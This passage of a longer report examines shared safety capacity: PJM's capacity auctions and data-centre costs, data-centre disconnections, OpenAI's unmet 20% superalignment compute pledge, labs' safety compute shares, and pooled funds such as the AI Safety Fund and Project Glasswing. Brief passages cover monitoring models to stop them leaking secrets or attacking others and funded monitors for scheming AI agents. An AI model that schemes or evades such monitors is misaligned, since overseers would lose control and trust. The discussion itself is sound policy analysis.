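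Real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until then, and private research outside the shared frontier gives it a reason to hurry again. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model. Publishing only safety findings would not end the race, because the labs would keep the capability results that decide who leads.

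## The electricity grid: data centres and the price of shared reliability

In the eastern United States, data centres have raised the price every customer pays for a reliable electricity supply. An independent monitor puts the added cost at $29.4 billion over four annual auctions. The owners made ordinary commercial decisions about where to build and how to protect their equipment, but the costs reached households because everyone on a grid shares its reliability.

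### Paying power plants to stand ready

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so a grid needs more power plants than it uses on an ordinary day. The extra plants cover heatwaves, cold snaps and breakdowns. Some run for only a few days a year and could not cover their costs by selling electricity, so many grid operators also pay owners to keep plants available. The industry calls this availability "capacity". The reserve is the capacity above the highest expected demand.

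The reserve is close to a public good. When supply runs short, the operator cuts off whole districts in turn, so a household that paid extra for reserve would lose power with its neighbours. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has long bought the same level of reliability for all of them.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes how PJM sets its capacity reserve. Its standard allows about one day with power cuts every ten years. PJM simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and breakdowns, and raises the reserve until shortages become that rare. For the year starting in June 2028, this method put the required capacity at 20% above peak demand.

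PJM then buys the capacity at auction, normally three years ahead. Plant owners state the lowest price they would accept for promising to be available, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted plant receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. Few households pay a price that changes with scarcity, so they do not bid, and PJM draws the demand curve for them. In the curve that Lahvis and colleagues show, the price falls from its maximum when supply is 99% of what PJM needs to half the maximum at 101.5% and zero at 106%.

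### One new customer and everybody's bill

Suppose households need 100 megawatts of capacity. Power plants offer 101 megawatts at $30 per megawatt per day, and additional capacity at $270. Households pay $3,000 a day. Then a data centre that needs 3 megawatts connects. The grid operator now has to buy 103 megawatts, which raises the price of every megawatt to $270 and the total daily bill to $27,810. The data centre pays $810 of that, and households pay $27,000, nine times as much as before for the same service.

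PJM's real auctions have followed this pattern. Lahvis and colleagues report that in the auction for 2026/27, including large new users in the forecast raised the total bill by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%.

Not all of this is a loss to society, because the households' extra $24,000 goes to the owners of power plants, and high prices normally attract new plants. Economists call this kind of effect a pecuniary externality and usually worry about it less than about factory smoke. But high prices increase supply only if somebody builds the plants.

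### Five auctions in PJM

The prices, totals and reserves below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated data centres' contribution by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without their demand. For the first three affected years, the amounts are calculated from percentages in Lahvis and colleagues' report. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, gave the latest figure in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

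| Year of supply | Price ($ per megawatt per day) | Total ($ billion) | Due to data centres ($ billion) | Reserve target | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 2.2 | no estimate | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

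In the latest auction, held in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity at $325 per megawatt per day for 365 days, which comes to $16.4 billion. Data centres account for 38% of that, and for 46% of the $63.6 billion total over four auctions. Customers pay less than the full $16.4 billion because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price.

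For a household that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity, the monthly charge is about $2.60 at the 2024/25 price and $29.70 at the 2028/29 price. If the 38% applies evenly, data centres account for about $11 of the 2028/29 charge. Actual bills depend on how each utility buys its power. In New Jersey, the average bill rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, and capacity rose from 6.5% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025.

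Data centres explain only part of the jump from $28.92. Without them, the 2025/26 auction would still have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice the year before. PJM had changed how it rates plants, which reduced the capacity it could count. The old price was also probably too low to last, because capacity payments at that level did not cover the costs that most types of plant could avoid by closing. The monitor's $29.4 billion also includes what data centres pay for their own capacity, so other customers lose less than that.

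The high prices have attracted very little new supply. The latest auction brought in 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts, or 4.4%, short of its requirement. The previous auction fell short by about 6,500 megawatts. Lahvis and colleagues attribute much of the problem to delays outside the market. New gas plants have taken an average of 7.4 years to get from application to a connection agreement, and estimates of the cost of building one have risen from about $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to as much as $3,000. The auction also sets prices for one year at a time, which gives investors little incentive to build a plant that will run for decades.

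A shortfall means thinner reserves and a higher risk of power cuts for every customer, including those who have never used an AI model. It doesn't mean that PJM will run out of power in 2028. Plant owners gain from the price increase but not from the extra risk, so the risk is the clearer externality.

PJM buys enough capacity to cover the data centres in its forecast, so customers may also be paying for demand that never arrives. Its forecasts have been both too low and too high. In summer 2025, large new users around Chicago and in Dominion Energy's Virginia territory drew 14% and 12% more power than expected, while in three other zones none of the expected additions appeared.

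### When data centres disconnect together

Data centres can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of their demand disappeared in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, traced the cause in its *Incident Review*.

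A lightning arrester, a device that diverts voltage surges to the ground, failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection system correctly cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, but local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during each short circuit.

Data centres have batteries that keep their servers running when the voltage dips, and many return to grid power as soon as it recovers. At some sites, the controls also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until somebody reconnects the site by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at almost the same instant and did not return for hours.

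With so much demand gone, the grid had too much power. Frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage peaked at 7% above normal before operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC found no significant operating problems, so the data centres did not nearly cause a blackout. NERC was concerned that grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant but had never seen customers disconnect on this scale.

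Data centres disconnected in large numbers again in February 2025, and on a much larger scale on 22 July 2026. In the July event, a mechanical failure took out another line in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. The voltage then rose, which set off a second wave of disconnections. Total demand across the region fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in PJM's history. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes; the rules allow 30.

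Every site kept its servers running, as its owner wanted. One data centre switching to its own generators does not harm the grid, so no single owner has much reason to change its settings. Problems arise when dozens of sites with similar settings react to the same dip. Power Magazine points out that the effects on the grid never appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log.

### Rules for connecting and cutting back

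The direct remedy is a "ride-through" rule, which requires equipment to stay connected during short disturbances. Wind and solar farms also disconnected too readily, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. NERC's binding standards still don't cover data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, told NERC to start changing that. NERC has until 31 December to submit the first standards, but PJM doesn't expect ride-through requirements until 2027. PJM filed its own ride-through rule in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). None of these rules has been in force long enough to show results.

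Texas, which has its own grid, addressed both grid connections and power shortages in Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. The law covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, prove that they control the site, and disclose any similar request they have made elsewhere in the state. These rules should reduce speculative applications, which make demand forecasts unreliable. In an emergency, the grid operator can make large users that connected after 2025 cut their consumption or run on their own generators. This requirement has barely any operating record because it applies only to recent connections. The law also creates a programme that pays large users to reduce demand voluntarily.

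Cutting back should work because shortages are rare and brief. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 22 large American grid areas, including PJM's, could together connect 76 gigawatts of new demand, about 10% of the country's peak, if the new users gave up 0.25% of their electricity over a year. Dvorkin and Silverman calculated in 2026 that connecting data centres on these terms would save PJM's region $15–16 billion a year compared with guaranteeing them full supply. Both results come from models and depend on data centres actually cutting back when told to.

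PJM proposed a version of this that would have let large users connect without bringing new capacity if they accepted power cuts ahead of grid emergencies. FERC rejected it on 9 October 2026, partly because it intruded on the states' control of retail rates and appeared to "discriminate against large loads", as T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reports. FERC did approve a registry of users above 50 megawatts, which should at least improve the forecasts.

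### Who pays for the new power plants

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-centre companies pledged at the White House on 4 March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres' demand. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules. All customers buy capacity in one auction at one price, so a company has no way to pay for its own effect on that price. Bowring wants data centres to sign contracts for their own new power plants, and wants PJM to hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for data centres that can't.

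PJM chose a one-time "backstop" purchase of about 6.8 gigawatts, also on 15-year terms. FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until 28 February 2027, and PJM has since proposed allocating the cost by growth in large users' demand. Households could still pay some of the cost. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports PJM's acknowledgement that the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts.

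Special tariffs are the states' main way to do this. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff that makes new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of requested connections then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The companies behind the other 17 gigawatts were evidently not sure enough of their plans to accept those terms. Such a tariff protects customers from paying for unused local grid equipment, but it doesn't address the auction price across the rest of PJM.

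The price cap has lowered bills more than any other measure so far. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips) reports that when PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 and the total $29.7 billion, so the cap saved customers roughly $13 billion. But the cap also weakens the incentive to build, and lower bills can't fix the shortfall. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop".

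Consumer advocates from five states want to go further and have asked FERC to postpone the next auction, due on 9 to 15 December 2026, until PJM takes data centres out of the forecast or FERC rules on their complaint. The monitor expects data-centre demand to add another $5 billion to $10 billion. PJM's board replied that buying less capacity would hurt reliability and that the cap already prevents further price rises (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). Both sides agree that data centres are a root cause of the shortage. If PJM dropped them from the forecast and they connected anyway, with no capacity of their own and no duty to cut back, everyone else's reserve would shrink further.

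### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, opposed the Ohio tariff because it singled out data centres from other large users. The complaint is reasonable in principle, since a megawatt has the same effect on the auction whether it runs a server or a steel furnace, and existing customers have no special claim to the cheap plants. FERC's objection to PJM's curtailment plan shows that the argument also carries legal weight. The case for singling out data centres is that they account for about 30 of the 32 gigawatts by which PJM expects peak demand to grow between 2024 and 2030. A rule for every user above 50 or 75 megawatts would treat steelworks and data centres alike and still cover most of the problem.

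Another argument is that big customers can lower everybody's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, and the evidence for this is decent. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices had generally risen less over the previous five years in American states where demand grew faster. But the fixed cost per customer falls only while the grid has spare capacity. PJM had a comfortable surplus in 2024/25 and has none now, so results from the earlier period are a poor guide to future prices.

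The industry is also right that it didn't create the slow permits or the queue for connections. With quicker construction, high prices would have brought new plants, and households' losses would have been temporary. That is a good reason to speed up construction, but it doesn't settle who should pay in the meantime. Data centre owners are better able than households to wait, bring their own supply or cut back for a few hours.

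Owners point out that they installed the protection behind sudden disconnections because voltage dips can damage servers and cooling equipment. PJM's engineers accept the need for it but think the settings are far too cautious. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the 2026 event, "We feel they are disconnecting too early". Whoever set up the controls chose the rule that counts three dips in a minute, and changing it should cost much less than a new power plant.

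### A unit, a price and an operator

Despite these disputes, grid regulators can measure how much capacity is missing. PJM aims for supply to fall short on no more than one day in ten years, has a method for converting that target into megawatts, and is 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs. AI has no agreed target for the risk of a serious failure and no accepted way to estimate how much a testing team or a cluster of chips would reduce that risk, so a developer that doubled its safety staff could not say how much of any gap it had closed.

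Reliability also has a market price, so the monitor could recalculate the bill without data centres and see how much it fell. A tax on AI's side effects would have to start with a guess at their size, because safety findings have no market price and the damage from a misused model may come years later and be hard to trace.

A grid operator can enforce its rules by refusing to connect a data centre or, under the Texas law, making it use less power in an emergency, and it can see within seconds whether the site has complied. The nearest equivalent in AI is a cloud company that stops renting chips to a careless developer and loses income by doing so. Google and Meta train models on chips they own, so no cloud company could cut them off in this way.

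## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and what labs spend on safety compute

The share of compute that AI developers give to safety is their closest equivalent to the grid's megawatts of reserve. In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, committing 20% of its compute to controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team meant to receive that compute, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything near that amount.

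### The wording of the promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI, which means making it do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led a new Superalignment team with the goal of solving the problem within four years.

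The percentage applied to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. OpenAI promised the compute for work on the problem, not specifically to the team. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, and it said the work would be in addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. Because OpenAI planned to share the results widely and counted the safety of other companies' models as part of the job, the pledge was an offer of shared safety capacity funded by one developer.

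Leike wrote in 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). That was true then, but OpenAI grew so fast that the same number of chips soon became a small part of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If OpenAI had secured roughly that many when it made the promise, 20% would be 20,600. If the promise meant only 5% a year for four years, the figure would be 5,150.

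| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | Share needed to supply 20,600 | Share needed to supply 5,150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

"Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger. Even so, the pledge was expensive mainly at the start.

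### Refused requests for chips

Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team's allocation never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips from the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget rounds could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

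The team did publish an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of chips kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said it had existed from the beginning.

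Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the team's other 25 or so members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in their reply and said safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about the 20% pledge, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

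According to one source, OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under that reading, OpenAI had until July 2027, and nobody could have proved a breach in 2024. OpenAI could also have counted other teams' alignment work, since it had promised the compute to the problem.

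Kahn's evidence is therefore stronger on what the team received than on whether OpenAI broke its pledge. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed about the shortfall, and Leike described a shortage under his own name. It is hard to believe that OpenAI planned to deliver the compute later, since it disbanded the team in the first year. Late delivery would also have been worth less. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage.

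### What a safety chip could earn elsewhere

A lab that promises compute for four years has to keep that promise in every quarterly budget, when the same chips could serve customers or help build the next model. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what a lab gives up by doing so. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) analyses the filing. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports that customers want more than it can supply.

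In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute for paying customers and took in $16.29 billion, nearly $7 for every dollar spent on that compute. Its total compute bill was $8.95 billion. Moving compute worth 1% of that total, about $90 million, from paying customers to safety research would cost roughly $610 million in sales at the average rate. The loss would probably be smaller, because the company would likely give up its least valuable sales first. Taking the compute from capability research instead would avoid the lost sales but put the company behind its rivals.

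Buying more chips takes time. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it typically pays more per unit for compute at short notice. Chips are also not perfectly interchangeable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes Anthropic's warning to investors that leased or dedicated equipment may suit it poorly if its needs change. For most research, though, the chips a safety team gets are ones that another team wanted.

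### Who could check

Anthropic does not disclose how it decides to split its computing power among training, research and serving customers. Cloud companies can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research because the two overlap.

Outsiders can count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by topic. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, the opposite of what their reputations would suggest. But the method gives a short post the same weight as a major result, and Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams now publish more. Counting titles also doesn't measure how many chips the work used.

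*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job, with its chip-hours and type of work, and publish totals. The paper argues that the basic version could not verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be small enough to verify a change as large as the one in the paper's example, where capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, but far too large for measuring safety research if its whole share is only a few percent.

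In 2023 OpenAI's own employees were best placed to notice a shortfall, but they had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. The pledge was a statement on OpenAI's website with no penalty attached, and the team did not get any chips as a result of Leike resigning and explaining why.

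### Six percent of research compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a figure for how much of the company's compute goes to safety. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

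The 6% is a cautious estimate, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. A lab that used 6% of its research compute purely for safety and another 10% for work that served both purposes could report either 6% or 16%, depending on how it counted the shared work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that labs have no standard method for the calculation and includes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. One week is also a small sample, since a single large training run could change the proportions.

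If safety gets 6% of a lab's research compute, it gets a smaller share of the lab's total compute. Suppose a lab has 100 chips, of which 27 serve paying customers, 7 provide free access and 66 do research, training and internal work. These are roughly Anthropic's proportions by spending in the first half of 2026, as estimated by Tom's Hardware. Six percent of 66 is about 4, so safety gets about 4% of the lab's chips. If the lab instead divided its compute evenly between research and customers, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, the same 6% would be only 3 chips.

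The reported share can also rise when safety research stays the same. If the lab with 66 research chips moved 26 of them from capability work to serving customers, its 4 safety chips would become 10% of the remaining 40. The lab might develop dangerous models more slowly, but it would produce no more safety findings.

Even 4% of Anthropic's compute is a lot. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on research, training and internal use in half a year. If the July week was typical, 6% of that went to safety, which is about $360 million, or 2% of revenue. Four percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 70,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the 20,600 in the table. OpenAI could therefore be spending more on safety today than it promised in 2023, though the promise covered only superintelligence alignment. Outsiders can't tell without a comparable figure from OpenAI.

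### Monitoring a company's own models

Part of a lab's safety compute goes to guarding its own systems and produces no research. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that monitoring its models uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the share varies substantially between workloads.

This 20% applies only to the compute that OpenAI monitors, so it is unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023. A lab with 100 chips would need about 6 more for monitoring if 30 of them ran monitored models, but only 1 more if 5 did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

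OpenAI has good reasons of its own to pay for this monitoring, because a model that leaked the company's secrets or damaged its systems would hurt it directly. The public also benefits when a monitor stops a model from attacking somebody else, which is one of the harms to outsiders that companies tend to neglect. But OpenAI's monitors do not protect a rival's models, and even if OpenAI published their design, each lab would still have to supply the chips to run them.

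Rivals benefit from published research, such as the December 2023 experiment, without paying for it. A company short of chips should therefore cut such research more readily than monitoring. OpenAI's refusals in 2023 and 2024 and its acceptance of a large monitoring bill in 2026 fit that prediction. They are weak evidence for it, though, because by 2026 the models had become much more capable and OpenAI had more to fear from them.

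A single safety percentage does not show this difference. If two labs each spent 6% of their research compute on safety, one on findings it published and the other on tools it kept to itself, only the first would add to the knowledge that other labs can use.

### What one developer will supply alone

Better access for outsiders could at least make the figures more reliable. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to its internal risk teams' and let them monitor figures such as the compute split. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge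 in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. If that is right, OpenAI has again promised more than it has delivered, although the agreements cover only a first phase.

Giving outside reviewers access to a lab does not guarantee that their findings will be published. METR examined the pace of research inside Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. The risk of helping other companies speed up is a serious reason to redact, and it would also apply to parts of a compute log.

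Even with perfect figures, each company would still decide how much safety research to do, and that decision depends partly on its rivals. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's position as accepting embedded evaluators on its own but slowing development only if the whole industry does. Gan's race model gives a reason for that position, since in the model one careful lab among three achieves much less than a common rule.

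A developer acting alone will therefore probably protect its own models and publish some useful findings, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can also report its spending. Other labs and the public still can't count on any particular amount of shared research, because the developer can reassign the chips in its next quarterly budget. A legal minimum share of compute for safety would limit that freedom, provided someone could tell safety work from capability work. Money already paid into a joint fund is easier to protect, because no single company can take it back when it revises its budget.

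## What AI companies have pooled: a research fund, security credits and a standards body

Four AI companies and several donors set up a joint fund for safety research in 2023, with a little over $10 million. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a security programme that began in 2026, is nominally worth about ten times as much, but nearly all of that is credit for using Anthropic's own models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which could become the largest of the three efforts if it pays for testing. So far they have not announced a budget or a launch.

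### A research fund of ten million dollars

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry-supported non-profit to identify good safety practice, advance research and help companies and governments share information. That October, the four companies and four donors committed more than $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

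The companies did not disclose how much each party gave. If the companies had paid for everything, they would have contributed an average of about $2.5 million each, so the true average is probably lower.

The money goes to independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups anywhere in the world. It is meant mainly to fund the development of tests for dangerous capabilities and better methods of red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The tests count as shared safety capacity because every developer can use them.

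The fund made its first grants in April 2024, to researchers it had invited. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supports research only on models that developers have already deployed. Grantees can't use the money to examine a model while its developer is still deciding whether to release it, which is when their findings would matter most. However, developers can use the grantees' tests on later models before releasing them.

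Two of the fund's products concern biological weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with text and images, about practical problems in virus research. A model that answers them well could help with dangerous laboratory work. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the dataset. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that their release was waiting for a review of whether the material was itself hazardous. The Forum was also paying for a laboratory trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The trial compares novices helped by an AI model with novices who have only the internet.

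The second round was larger. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients who received more than $5 million in total, or about $450,000 each on average. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors that look for scheming by AI agents without access to the model's internal workings. The fund had called for proposals about a year earlier and received more than 100 applications. Financing a hundred projects at the same average would have cost about $45 million. With enough money for only about one in ten, the fund probably turned down some useful proposals along with the weak ones.

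The fund's management also became less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it at first. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call for proposals, stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critics of those companies could win grants. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which the companies support, took over. There is no sign that the Forum has turned away critics, but applicants now have to trust an industry body to treat them fairly.

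The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money is for narrow projects on urgent problems. In 2023 the companies expected further contributions, but the Forum still gives the total as "$10 million+". If the total is close to that, less than half of the money can be left.

The fund's $10 million is tiny beside the industry's spending on compute. The five largest cloud operators spend $181.5 billion a quarter, or $10 million about every seven minutes. That spending includes buildings and equipment for ordinary cloud services, so Anthropic's own compute bill may be a fairer comparison. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends $10 million on compute in about five hours.

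These comparisons exaggerate the problem in one respect. Industry spending was far lower in 2023, and safety research doesn't have to grow in proportion to data centres, because a question set needs experts more than chips. The 322 virology questions are probably worth much more to the industry than they cost, but that is also a reason to expect a bigger fund. Unlike the project in the ten-owner example, a project that costs a few hundred thousand dollars and serves every large developer should be worth its full cost even to one large owner. Companies that decline to pay for such projects are either relying on each other to pay or don't value the results very highly.

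### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company held it back from general release and launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders access first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

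Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. The partners contribute staff and knowledge of their own code, but Anthropic pays for most of the computing, which makes the arrangement closer to a donation from one developer than to a fund with several contributors.

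Access is excludable, since Anthropic decides who gets it. But when somebody repairs a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the new version is safer, including Anthropic's competitors and people who have never heard of the project.

The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute to serve paying customers, so providing $100 million of credits might use about $15 million of compute. The credits don't add to Anthropic's larger spending on compute for research and training. The full cost could be higher, because compute was scarce and some of it might otherwise have gone to paying users.

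The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On these numbers, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws.

AI can use compute to find software flaws very quickly, but a person still has to deal with each report. A maintainer confirms that the flaw is real and finds its cause, then writes a fix, checks that it doesn't break anything else, and releases a new version. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with other jobs. AI can draft the fix, but somebody who knows the program still has to decide whether to accept it.

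A flaw must be both found and repaired, so the slower step limits how many flaws a programme removes. Suppose a programme can find 1,000 flaws a month but maintainers can repair only 50. Doubling the credits would raise the number found to 2,000, but the number removed would stay at 50. Paying for enough maintainers to repair 100 would double the number removed without any additional compute.

The 4% figure probably overstates the shortage. Maintainers may have repaired flaws that nobody has yet marked as fixed, and some of the reports must have been recent. Security researchers usually give maintainers about 90 days before publishing a flaw, so a programme that finds flaws quickly will always have many outstanding. Some flaws may also be too minor to deserve attention. A count of dangerous flaws still open after 90 days would be better evidence. Still, 4,866 reports are a lot of work for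 maintainers, and the gap is large enough that delays in recording fixes seem unlikely to explain all of it.

If each of the 4,866 flaws took a skilled person three days to clear, the work would take about 66 person-years and, at $200,000 a year, cost roughly $13 million. That is more than three times Anthropic's cash donation but only about an eighth of the face value of the credits. Both the three days and the salary are guesses, and even with the money, it would take time to find or train people who know an obscure program well. But if the guesses are even roughly right, moving part of the commitment from credits to salaries would have made more software safe.

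AI companies prefer to give credits because they already have compute, can value it at its sale price, and gain users who become familiar with their products. They have also donated credits to public research in the United States. If a pooled effort accepts contributions in whatever form suits the giver, it can easily end up with plenty of compute and too few people to use it well.

Finding flaws has some value even before they are repaired, because maintainers can deal with the worst first and owners of affected systems can take other precautions. But unrepaired flaws become more dangerous over time, since attackers with similar models may find them independently.

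### A standards body that does not exist yet

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international coordination on the pace of AI development. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories disagreed about who should build those tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design voluntary arrangements before the government stepped in.

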